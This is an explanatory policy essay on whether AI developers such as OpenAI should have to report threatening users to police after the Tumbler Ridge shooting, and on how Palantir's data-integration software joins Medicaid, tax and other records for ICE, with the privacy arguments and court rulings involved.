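On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025, and the company had banned her without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. CFJC Today's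 *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she then used a second account, which the company found only after the police had published her name.

OpenAI said that the conversations had not shown an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. SeekYourSounds reports that the company was cautious because a visit from the police can itself be distressing. Later that month, an OpenAI vice-president wrote that the company would refer the account if it discovered it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*.

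American law left OpenAI free to decide whether to refer the conversations to the police. The company had searched them for its own reasons, and its staff had read them. If the staff believed in good faith that lives were in danger, the 1986 Act's emergency exception would have covered a referral. If the Act doesn't apply to chatbots, no exception was needed. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting the following February.

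The victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. On 7 December the company asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also reports the company's defence that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. The refusals may show that the safeguards often worked, but a developer could also look for users whose prompts are refused that often.

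### Whether the law should require a report

The best argument for a duty to report is that the developer may be the only one who knows about a threat. A company that sets its own threshold for reporting also has reasons to set it high, since referrals annoy customers and draw attention to how closely it reads their chats. Since 1976, California's courts have required therapists to protect people their patients threaten, even though confidentiality matters at least as much in therapy as in a conversation with ChatGPT.

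Unlike a therapist, who has training and knows the patient, a developer has text from hundreds of millions of strangers. Planned attacks are so rare that filters flag mostly innocent people. If companies faced penalties only for the threats they missed, they would report doubtful cases, and armed officers would visit people who had been writing fiction or describing an unwanted violent thought. Some people in crisis would stop confiding in a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help. Others would move to open models on their own computers. A duty to report threats to police in every country would also oblige developers to identify some dissidents to governments that treat protest as terrorism.

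Canada is considering a broader approach in Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted.

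A narrow duty to report would avoid many of these problems. It could apply only after a trained reviewer has read a conversation and found a credible threat to someone's life, and it could protect companies that make honest mistakes, whether by reporting or by failing to report. It should not require companies to scan conversations, which in the United States would also risk making every developer an agent of the police. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations.

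The effect of a legal duty to report would depend heavily on its wording. A law that copied OpenAI's 2025 threshold would probably not have changed what happened before Tumbler Ridge, because the company concluded that the account didn't meet that threshold. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police. If that is right, a duty would have made a difference only by dropping the requirement that the danger be imminent or by preventing managers from overruling the staff who had read the conversations.

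## How data-integration software joins agency records

When OpenAI refers a user to the police, the police usually learn about one person. Agencies already hold records on almost everyone, but in many separate databases. Firms such as Palantir help agencies join these databases.

### Who collects, holds and joins the data

When someone applies for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, a state office collects their address. The state passes the address to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which is then legally responsible for its copy, and this is roughly what "owning" data means for an agency. If CMS sends the address to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, CMS is sharing data. ICE can keep the address on its own computers or pay a company to host it. Linking the address to the same person's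 arrest record and car registration is data integration.

LexisNexis gathers and sells personal data, while Palantir mainly joins records that others have collected, which makes them far more useful to ICE. 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* reported in August 2026 that ICE plans to keep buying LexisNexis data for use in a Palantir platform. In a public letter, Palantir (2026) describes its role in one ICE tool as data integration, which lets ICE use sources it already has access to. Palantir apparently hosts the tool too, since *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, gives the system's name as Palantir Federal Cloud Service.

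### From separate records to one profile

Suppose an investigator is looking for a man called Daniel Reyes. His immigration file has his date of birth and an address from 2019. A health programme has a newer address for a "D. Reyes", and a vehicle register lists a van owned by a "Daniel Reyez".

Engineers first connect the software to the three databases. The software can copy the records into a new store and update the copies every night, or it can leave the records in place and query each database when someone searches. Copying makes searches faster, but it creates a second set of records that someone has to protect, correct and eventually delete.

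The engineers then map the records to common objects, such as person, address and vehicle. If one database stores a birth date as 03/05/85 and another as March 5, 1985, the software has to treat them as the same date. The mapping also defines relationships between objects, such as a person owning a vehicle. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government*, by the researcher Nicole Bennett, describes Palantir's Gotham platform as breaking an agency's data into its smallest components and then connecting them. Officials can then search by characteristics as specific as a tattoo.

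The next step, record linkage, is deciding whether the three records describe the same man. This is easy if all three contain the same Social Security number and nobody mistyped it. Otherwise the software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and should treat a match on a rare detail as stronger evidence than a match on a common one. Suppose one person in 25,000 has Reyes's date of birth and one in 2,000 has his surname. A database of 10 million people would then contain, on average, 0.2 strangers who match on both (10,000,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 2,000), so a match is probably him. If one person in 100 had his surname, the database would contain an average of four such strangers, and a match would probably be somebody else. Accepting "Reyez" as a misspelling helps the software find the van but also matches more strangers.

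The investigator can now search for Reyes and see one profile with both addresses and the van. The software may score each address by how likely he is to live there, and the newer one would probably score higher. Access permissions control what each user sees, so the investigator might see the address from the health programme but not the diagnosis stored beside it. An audit log records who searched for whom and when, which could later reveal that an officer had looked up his former wife.

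Bennett estimates that investigators can do in hours or less what once took weeks of checking separate systems. This speed also makes it practical to search for people they would not have spent weeks investigating.

### What language models add

Most of these steps don't need a language model, and agencies were linking records long before chatbots existed. Language models help with text that doesn't fit into a database. A warrant might mention in its fourth paragraph that a man sometimes stays with his sister at 212 Elm Street. Finding that address used to require a person to read the warrant, but a model can extract such details from thousands of documents.

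The DHS list describes this use. One of ICE's tools uses commercially available language models only to pull addresses from warrants and rap sheets, which are records of a person's arrests. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a model that summarises tips from the public so that staff can find urgent ones sooner. According to these descriptions, no language model chooses whom to arrest. But a model could record the sister's home as the man's, and the mistake would look like a correct address on a map. The department relies on officers to check the results.

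### How an accurate system can be wrong most of the time

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 10 million records, and 5,000 of them belong to people it is looking for. Its software finds 95% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sought | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,995 | 9,985,005 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 14,745 | 9,985,255 | 10,000,000 |

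Only about a third of the flags are correct (4,750 ÷ 14,745 ≈ 32%). As with the filters that scan chatbot conversations, most flags are wrong because the people sought are rare. An officer who trusts the software because it is "99.9% accurate" would go to the wrong person about twice as often as the right one.

A stricter rule, such as requiring the date of birth to match as well as the name, would reduce wrong flags. If it cut them to 0.01%, about 1,000 would remain, and more than four flags in five would be right. The stricter rule would also miss more of the people sought, for example when a clerk had mistyped a birth date. If it found only 80% of them, four flags in five would still be right, but it would miss 1,000 people instead of 250.

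The agency could also search fewer records. If it knew that all 5,000 people lived in a state with a million records, the original rule would produce 995 wrong flags instead of 9,995. Adding databases tends to increase wrong flags when they mostly contain people nobody is looking for. Up-to-date addresses, fingerprints and a careful human check before any arrest would also reduce mistakes.

### The order against information silos

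On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required agency heads, as far as the law allows, to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to remove their agencies' own rules against sharing or consolidating them. It also called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held in outside companies' databases.

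Agencies sometimes have to join records to find fraud. For example, two states can discover that a man is claiming unemployment benefits in both only if someone compares their lists. But the order's wording covers much more than comparisons like this. It doesn't mention Palantir or require anyone to build a single database, and an executive order can't repeal privacy laws. Its main effect was to make sharing the default within the government, where officials had previously needed a reason to share.

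### What the documents show about ELITE

The best-documented American example is Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a tool that Palantir built for ICE. According to the DHS list, it was first used on 7 June 2025. 404 Media made it public in January 2026 in *‘ELITE’*, an article based on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony. ELITE shows potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. According to a policy brief, University of Michigan (2026), the score depends on how recent and accurate the information is likely to be, and ICE pays private investigators to verify it.

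ICE has used Palantir's software since 2011. *How Palantir Is Expanding the Surveillance State* (Brown, 2025) quotes an April 2025 ICE procurement document for a larger system, ImmigrationOS, intended to help with "streamlining selection and apprehension operations". ImmigrationOS builds on an older Palantir system that links records about a suspect across databases. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found that the public record doesn't show whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS or a separate product, and lacks reliable information on ELITE's exact data sources and accuracy.

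The department and Palantir both describe ELITE as a tool with a limited role. The department says ELITE outputs only addresses in a standard format, and that this output is not a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect anyone. Palantir says ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges.

ICE officers also use ELITE to see where potential targets are concentrated, according to sworn testimony in Oregon from an officer whom court records call JB. JB compared the tool to Google Maps and said officers would not bother with a house that had one pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which gives officers a reason to prefer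 areas with many potential targets.

The two descriptions can both be true, because a map that shows one man's likely address also shows where hundreds of such addresses lie close together. Palantir may well have designed ELITE for finding individuals, but officers can still use it to choose a neighbourhood. A leaked user guide suggests that ICE expected this. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants Palantir to end its contract with ICE, the guide instructs operators to switch off filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset".

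Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that Mustafa Kasubhai, the judge in the Oregon case, found in February 2026 that ELITE marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than some past contact with the immigration authorities. A person who had immigrated lawfully and become a citizen could therefore appear on the map. The judge also cited testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

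In one operation, officers in the town of Woodburn saw a man get into a white van. They ran the number plate through a database, concluded that the registered owner was on a target list and followed the van without confirming who was driving. The database could identify the van's owner but not its driver. Kasubhai barred ICE from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless an officer first decides that the particular person is likely to escape, but the order does not restrict the software. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

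At a trade show in May 2026, ICE official Matthew Elliston said that Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80%, according to Latin Times, which cited a 404 Media report. He also said that the system joins 30 to 40 datasets and reduces hours of investigation to 10 or 15 minutes. The 404 Media report, *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*, drew on accounts from four people who attended the conference.

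Elliston's figures are hard to reconcile with the testimony about inaccurate leads, though the software may have improved in the months between the two accounts. No published study explains how ICE counts a success. The rate would rise if officers chose targets whose addresses were already nearly certain, so it doesn't show that four in five of all the addresses in ELITE are right.

### Medicaid records and the limits of a filter

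ELITE's addresses come partly from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) reports that ICE and CMS signed an agreement in 2025 that would let ICE receive personal data on nearly 80 million Medicaid patients. More than 20 states sued. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that in December 2025 federal judge Vince Chhabria let health officials share certain details about immigrants in those states without lawful status, including addresses, dates of birth and immigration status.

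In January, Medicaid officials improperly sent ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed it on to Palantir. The states revealed this in a court filing in July, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir responded that the dataset "had been purged", in NPR's words. The Justice Department has admitted that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services mistakenly sent ICE the same dataset again.

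The ruling depends on separating people without lawful status from everyone else, which may be difficult. KFF, a health policy research group that Bove quotes, warned that this would be impossible if the government's data resemble the data available to researchers. Filtering also depends on accurate records. If a patient became a lawful resident last year and her file still lists her old status, the software will select her record and ICE will get her address.

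Palantir says in its letter that any sharing it facilitates across departments follows the law, including the Privacy Act. Its software can enforce a rule that someone has entered, such as hiding a field from certain users. But it can't determine whether ICE was entitled to a file unless someone records where the file came from and what the agreement or court order allows.

### Voter files, observers and tax records

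Other reported uses are less certain. *ICE tried to share voter data with Palantir* (Turner, 2026) relays reporting by the news site Democracy Docket on internal documents that a legal group obtained through a lawsuit. An internal report from July 2026 listed data on voters in six states, including Michigan and Georgia, as "pending" entry into ELITE. The documents are good evidence that officials meant to add the data, but a source familiar with the matter told Democracy Docket that the data never became part of ELITE.

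Turner also reports that, according to court filings, ICE has stored dossiers in ELITE, including photographs and number plates, on people who observe its operations. The Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly denied having a database of such observers. In March 2026 its lawyer told a court that a search had found no data on two of them, according to Mother Jones (2026). The same month, Palantir denied being involved in building a database of protesters or knowing of one. If the filings are right, these denials might still be literally true, because ICE could keep observers' details in ELITE without a separate database.

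There is less evidence about the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), than about ICE. Techdirt lists the IRS among the agencies that have hired Palantir for data integration, and IRS criminal investigators have used the company's software for years to connect records in fraud cases. Brown cites a May 2025 New York Times report that the IRS and the Social Security Administration were talking to Palantir about buying its technology. These talks don't show that either agency shared its records with anyone. The Treasury, which includes the IRS, called the suggestion that agencies were sharing taxpayer information inappropriately "not only incorrect but dangerous".

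### Whether anyone is building a single database

The New York Times report also said that the administration had sought access to hundreds of pieces of information about citizens and others, including bank account numbers, student debt and medical claims. This and the March 2025 order raised the fear that Palantir would help merge everything the government knows about each person. Brown noted at the time that nobody could tell how much merging had happened.

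Other reports in spring 2025 were more specific. WIRED reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, was building a "master database" for finding immigrants, and CNN reported that Palantir was involved. 404 Media reported that Congressman Gerry Connolly cited a whistleblower who said the database would combine Social Security, tax and health records. These accounts partly support one another, but they rely largely on unnamed sources. They describe a plan for immigration enforcement, not a finished file on every American.

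Palantir denies working on any master database that would unify federal departments' records. It says that each customer's installation of its software is legally and technically separate from the others, and that its having several government contracts is therefore not evidence of one large database.

EFF replied that its concern was ICE's ability to search many databases through one interface, and that it had never accused Palantir of building one central database. For an ICE agent, using that interface may be no different from searching a single database.

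Evidence since then supports EFF's narrower claim. ICE has joined dozens of datasets, including health records and probably commercial data, and its officers can access information on about 20 million people from their phones. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reports that the agency is also moving the system that tracks visa screening onto Foundry, another Palantir platform, even though a 2022 audit of those records remains unresolved.

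No contract, court filing or manual made public so far shows a single database on everyone in the United States, and twenty million people are about 6% of the population. Palantir's denial is therefore probably accurate, but separate installations are a weaker barrier to combining records than the company implies. Even if ICE's installation cannot search the health department's, ICE can load a copy of health records into its own, as it did with the Medicaid data.

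### What a common search layer can do

Suppose the health, tax and immigration agencies each keep their own database, and a search service connects all three. When an official types in a person's name, the service searches each database, matches the records it gets back and displays them on one page. The official sees almost exactly what a single database would have shown.

Keeping the databases separate still has practical advantages. The health agency can limit its replies to addresses, keep its own log of requests or cut the connection. It can answer questions about one named person but refuse to list every man under 40 with a certain illness. A thief who breaks into the tax database doesn't automatically get the health records. But these advantages shrink once the service stores copies, or keeps a permanent index of which records belong to the same person. The Medicaid dataset was evidently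 a copy, since Palantir had data to purge.

Well-designed permissions can prevent a good deal of misuse by requiring a case number before a search, hiding medical details, blocking bulk downloads and removing access when an officer changes jobs. But they can't correct a wrong address, and they don't restrain an agency whose managers want everyone to have access.

Permissions can be loose, as they are at ICE. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials in different regions said that every deportation officer gets a phone with ELITE on it. One officer from the recent hiring surge said that recruits can use the app before they have passed a full background check. ICE has not published a privacy assessment of ELITE, which might explain the access rules.

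Audit logs can help find misuse that permissions didn't prevent. Palantir says its platforms log every interaction and that nobody can erase the log. If an officer sold a woman's address to her violent former husband, investigators could trace the search afterwards. But they would need a reason to look. Thousands of officers make searches every day, and an improper search looks like the others unless each entry also records why the officer made it. Logs are also of little use against a search that the agency itself ordered, because an auditor would find that the officer had followed instructions.

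## Whether joining lawfully held records violates privacy

Agencies collected most of the records in these systems lawfully, and an officer who searches them may break no rule. Critics argue that joining the records can still violate people's privacy. Their argument has four premises: people gave each agency data for a limited purpose, joined records reveal things that no single record does, officials gain new power over the people described, and existing rules don't adequately check that power.

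How well the premises hold depends on what the joined records are used for. Comparing benefit claims to detect fraud, using a health programme's addresses to arrest people, and searching for everyone who attended a protest all involve joining records, but they raise quite different worries.

### What people gave the data for

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. She calls this contextual integrity. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking but may not tell the patient's employer.

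Fraud detection usually fits the norms. Someone who claims unemployment benefit expects the state to check whether he has a job. If the state asks a neighbouring state whether he is claiming there too, it is still using his details to decide whether he qualifies, which is why he gave them.

Using health addresses for arrests fits badly with what patients were told when they gave them. From at least 2013, ICE had a policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and the government told patients so on its health insurance website, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (August 2025). People without lawful status can't get full federal Medicaid, but it can pay for their emergency care. A man who gave his address after a car crash could therefore read on an official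 website that ICE would not use it to find him. The protest search fits worst, because people don't register their cars to let the police learn which demonstrations they attend.

Defenders can reply that the law determines what records may be used for, whatever people expect. A 1952 statute, which predates Medicaid, requires agencies to give the immigration authorities information on the identity and location of noncitizens on request. Judge Vince Chhabria, who wrote the August order, doubted that CMS could have kept its policy if the Department of Homeland Security had objected. This is a good legal answer but a poor one to the man in hospital, because officials encouraged him to rely on a promise they may have had no power to keep.

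EFF has also argued in court that patients never consented to this use of their data, as Bove reported. Consent seems a weaker ground than the broken promise, because taxpayers don't consent to most uses of their data either, and a fraud check wouldn't work if people committing fraud could refuse it.

### What joined records reveal

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove calls gathering scattered facts about a person "aggregation". He treats it as a separate harm from collecting the facts, because people who disclosed each fact didn't expect anyone to see them together. For example, a new address, a change in tax filing status and a child's move to another school together suggest a divorce, though the divorce appears in none of the three records.

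The Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A journalist had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet. Most entries on a rap sheet are public somewhere, in a courthouse or a police station, but the Court held that the man still had a privacy interest in the compiled version. The difficulty of finding the scattered entries had protected him, which the Court called "practical obscurity". The case gives critics only limited support, because it concerned release to the public under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Court didn't object to the FBI having compiled the sheet.

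Aggregation matters most in the protest search. Suppose a city has 500,000 cars, and number-plate readers near its main square record 4,000 of them on the day of one protest and 4,000 on the day of another. If the traffic were random, about 32 cars would be on both lists (4,000 × 4,000 ÷ 500,000). If 230 are on both, most of their owners probably had a reason to come twice. The police can get the owners' names from the vehicle register, and could use employment records to remove those who work nearby. They then have a fairly good list of committed protesters, though it also includes a few shoppers.

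Fraud detection also reveals something new, such as that one man is claiming benefits in two states, but he has no good reason to expect the government not to find out. The addresses in Medicaid files reveal much less, because ICE learns little about a patient except where to find him. So although this is the most controversial of the three cases, the objection to it depends little on what combining records reveals. It rests mainly on the broken promise and on what ICE does when it arrives at the patient's home.

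### Whether it matters that the state already has the data

A defender of data integration can say that the government learns nothing new by joining records, because agencies already hold them lawfully and officials could always have telephoned one another. On this view, it would be odd if people's privacy depended on civil servants being slow, just as a burglar has no right to escape because two police forces keep separate records.

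The argument that the government already holds the records would also justify letting the police read census forms, which American law forbids. In 1943, after Congress had suspended that protection for the war, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington.

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse their stored data automatically. Hesse's police had been using Palantir's software for this. The court held that such analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection, because it puts old data to a new use and can also reveal things about a person that the police did not know before.

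The court held that the further an analysis can reach, the stronger the reason police need for it, but it did not ban the software. If a law lets police search almost any data by almost any method, they need signs of a specific danger to something as important as a person's life. A law can accept weaker grounds if it restricts the data and the methods. The court was concerned about bystanders, because police files also contain witnesses and people who reported crimes. Neither law met the court's standard, so it struck down Hamburg's at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

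The ruling changed the conditions for using these systems but didn't stop them from spreading. Hesse passed a new law in the summer of 2023 and kept the software. Bavaria authorised a Palantir system in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg passed a law for one in November 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025.

American courts have not gone as far, though one case comes close. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that an FBI search for a US resident's messages can raise a separate Fourth Amendment question, even when the FBI already holds the foreign intelligence data it is searching. The trial judge then found, in a decision that became public in January 2025, that the FBI should have obtained a warrant. That case concerned the contents of private messages, so addresses or number plates may well get less protection.

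### What officials can do with joined records

Practical obscurity used to limit officials as well as journalists, because an agency that needed days to find one person had to choose its targets. Software that can find someone in minutes removes much of that limit.

In *The Digital Person* (2004), Solove finds Kafka's *The Trial* a better comparison for this power than Orwell's Big Brother. The novel's defendant suffers mainly because officials have a file he can't see and make decisions he can't contest.

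Even a fraud check can work this way. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income from the tax office. The software often spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights, so a woman who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported nothing. The government would then demand repayment unless she could prove that she didn't owe it. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

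ICE can use addresses from health data to arrest people, which also affects patients it never looks for. Medicaid officials and health providers described immigrants leaving the programme and using less emergency and preventive care, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. They gave this evidence for the suing states, so independent figures would be more convincing. But the reaction is easy to believe. A lawyer for an immigrants' rights group told Bangor Daily News (2026) that states had "constantly reassured people" that nobody would use their health information against them.

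Officials could use a list of protesters to punish people for their opinions, for example by refusing a visa or starting a tax audit. Even an unused list could do harm, because some people who heard of it would stay home from protests. American courts are reluctant to act on that effect alone. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, because the plaintiffs complained only that the existence of the surveillance discouraged them from taking part.

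Keeping records apart can also do great harm. The US Air Force convicted an airman of assaulting his wife and stepson in 2012 but didn't report the conviction to the FBI's database for gun sales. He passed background checks, bought guns and in 2017 killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Large sums of money are also at stake. The Labor Department's inspector general found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic unemployment payments by checking for claimants who had filed in several states, were in prison, had died or had used suspicious email addresses.

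These examples show that keeping all records separate would be a mistake. But in both cases a narrow link, such as sending convictions to one database for one kind of decision, would have been enough. The March 2025 order against information silos did not distinguish between links like these and letting officials search everything about everyone.

### What American law requires

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main American law on agency records. It bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without their written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The agency must also publish a description of each system of records and normally let people see and correct their own records.

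The exception most open to interpretation is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses and publishes it for comment. Preventing benefit fraud is plainly a compatible use for a benefits agency to list. But a health agency that lists helping other agencies enforce the law has to argue that using records to arrest patients is compatible with collecting them to pay for treatment. Courts can reject that argument, but only if someone notices the listed use in the official register and sues.

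Another exception lets an agency give records to a law enforcement agency whose head asks for them in writing. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so most of the people ICE is looking for can't rely on it. Even a citizen who sues for damages generally has to show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully and that this cost them money. In 2012 the Supreme Court decided that distress alone isn't enough.

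The Privacy Act is stricter about protests. Agencies may not keep records of how people exercise First Amendment rights, such as free speech and assembly, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it, or the record is pertinent to authorised law enforcement. Agencies can exempt their police files from many parts of the Act, but not from this rule. The law enforcement exception weakens the rule because an official could describe a list of 230 car owners as part of an investigation into one broken window.

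In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, in which agencies use computers to compare records, mainly to decide who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover overpayments. The agencies must sign an agreement that sets out the purpose, legal authority and expected savings, and a board at each federal agency involved must approve it. The agreement lasts up to 18 months and can be extended for a year. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it generally has to verify the information independently, notify the person and give them time to contest the findings. Rules like these might have prevented much of the damage from Robodebt.

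The matching rules therefore protect people best in the least worrying of the three cases. They don't cover comparing health records with a list of people to deport, or number plates with a list of suspected protesters, because neither comparison decides anyone's benefits. A person detained because of a wrong match may get less warning than a person who could lose $50 a week in benefits.

### What the courts have decided

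The Medicaid case has depended as much on how the government made its decision as on privacy. In August 2025 Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, blocked the data sharing because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without considering the damage to Medicaid, though he found nothing "categorically unlawful" about the idea itself. Officials then wrote explanations, which he called "hardly masterpieces" in an order of 29 December but accepted as enough to justify sharing basic details about people without lawful status. He held that the 1952 statute requires agencies to share such details, and that the Privacy Act and the rules on medical privacy allow disclosure for law enforcement.

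The order bars officials from sharing these details if they can't separate them from other people's records or from medical information. It covers only data from the 22 states that sued, so it doesn't protect patients in Texas.

The government has struggled to comply. CMS wrongly sent a file on millions of people in January. NPR reported that it also sent one on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens, and that Chhabria temporarily stopped the sharing for immigration enforcement in late May. CMS then sent the larger file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, but found a day later that half a dozen users still had the January version. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies but that it was technically difficult to be sure.

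At a hearing on 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about letting it have data on people with temporary permission to stay, including those who came to the country as children. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the scope of his order. No agreement appears to have become public since.

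Another judge ruled the other way on a similar plan. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* describes a New York case in which non-profits tried to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The judge refused because the non-profits hadn't shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the plan is lawful.

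Tax records have stronger protection, under a detailed law that Congress passed in 1976. The IRS may disclose an address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, but the requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, and only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the answer. In 2025 ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and got 47,289, all sent to one ICE employee, according to Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). For nine in ten of those people, the IRS had matched a name and a tax number without comparing addresses. ICE only had to fill the address field with text containing a number that resembled a postcode, and some entries read "Unknown Address".

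The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled on this twice. In February 2026 it held that the written agreement between the two agencies was probably lawful, since the 1976 law lets the IRS disclose addresses. On 8 September it upheld a block on the way the IRS had carried out the agreement, because the IRS didn't require an address from ICE or limit its answers to the investigators. The rulings are consistent because a lawful agreement can still lead to unlawful sharing. The judges also warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for staff who wilfully disclose tax information illegally, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

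A judge in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already has. According to Thomson Reuters, the government argues on appeal that the agreement "merely clarifies" the IRS's existing duties and that the February ruling supports it. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the appeal judges suggested at a hearing on 7 October that the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's tax return. The judges do not appear to have ruled by early December.

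On 22 June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, found that the administration's overhaul of SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and ordered the government to dismantle it, according to Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion*. The overhaul had extended SAVE to people born in the United States, drawn on Social Security records and allowed bulk searches, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. The critics' claim about inadequate rules is therefore too sweeping for citizens, though states had already used the overhauled system to check their voter lists before the ruling.

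People can bring such cases only if they know roughly which records the government has joined. On 21 April 2026, the group American Oversight (2026) sued five agencies for their contracts and communications with Palantir and their policies on sharing data with the company. The agencies are ICE, the Department of Homeland Security, the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. None had produced records when the group requested them, and no results from the lawsuit appear to be public.

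### Whether obeying the law is enough

Palantir and EFF argued about this publicly in 2026. In its letter of 6 March, Palantir called its legal responsibilities "the floor" for a broader assessment of risk. It said that it regularly turns down work and that it had built privacy controls into its software before European law required them. It also argued that a company protects rights better by working with agencies that face hard choices than by avoiding them.

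EFF asked what Palantir had done beyond that minimum in its work for ICE, including which reports of misuse the company had received, what it had changed and when. Palantir described its general procedures and said confidentiality limited what it could disclose. That may be true of contract details, but it hardly explains why the company couldn't give even one anonymous example of a change it had made.

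EFF also objected that Palantir had named no lawful basis for using Medicaid data. Palantir could reasonably have cited Chhabria's ruling two months earlier that ICE could have certain addresses. But in the same case, CMS broke the court's order and ICE passed the file on, so Palantir received data that ICE should never have had. A promise to follow the law guarantees little when a supplier relies on an agency to know what is lawful, because the supplier will repeat the agency's mistakes.

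In EFF's view, the company gave a legal answer to a human rights question. The Medicaid dispute supports this distinction, since a statute can permit officials to break a promise that patients had good reason to trust. Still, somebody has to decide which lawful uses are wrong, and it is not obvious that a software company should. Voters can't replace the people who run Palantir's ethics reviews the way they can replace a government whose immigration policy they dislike.

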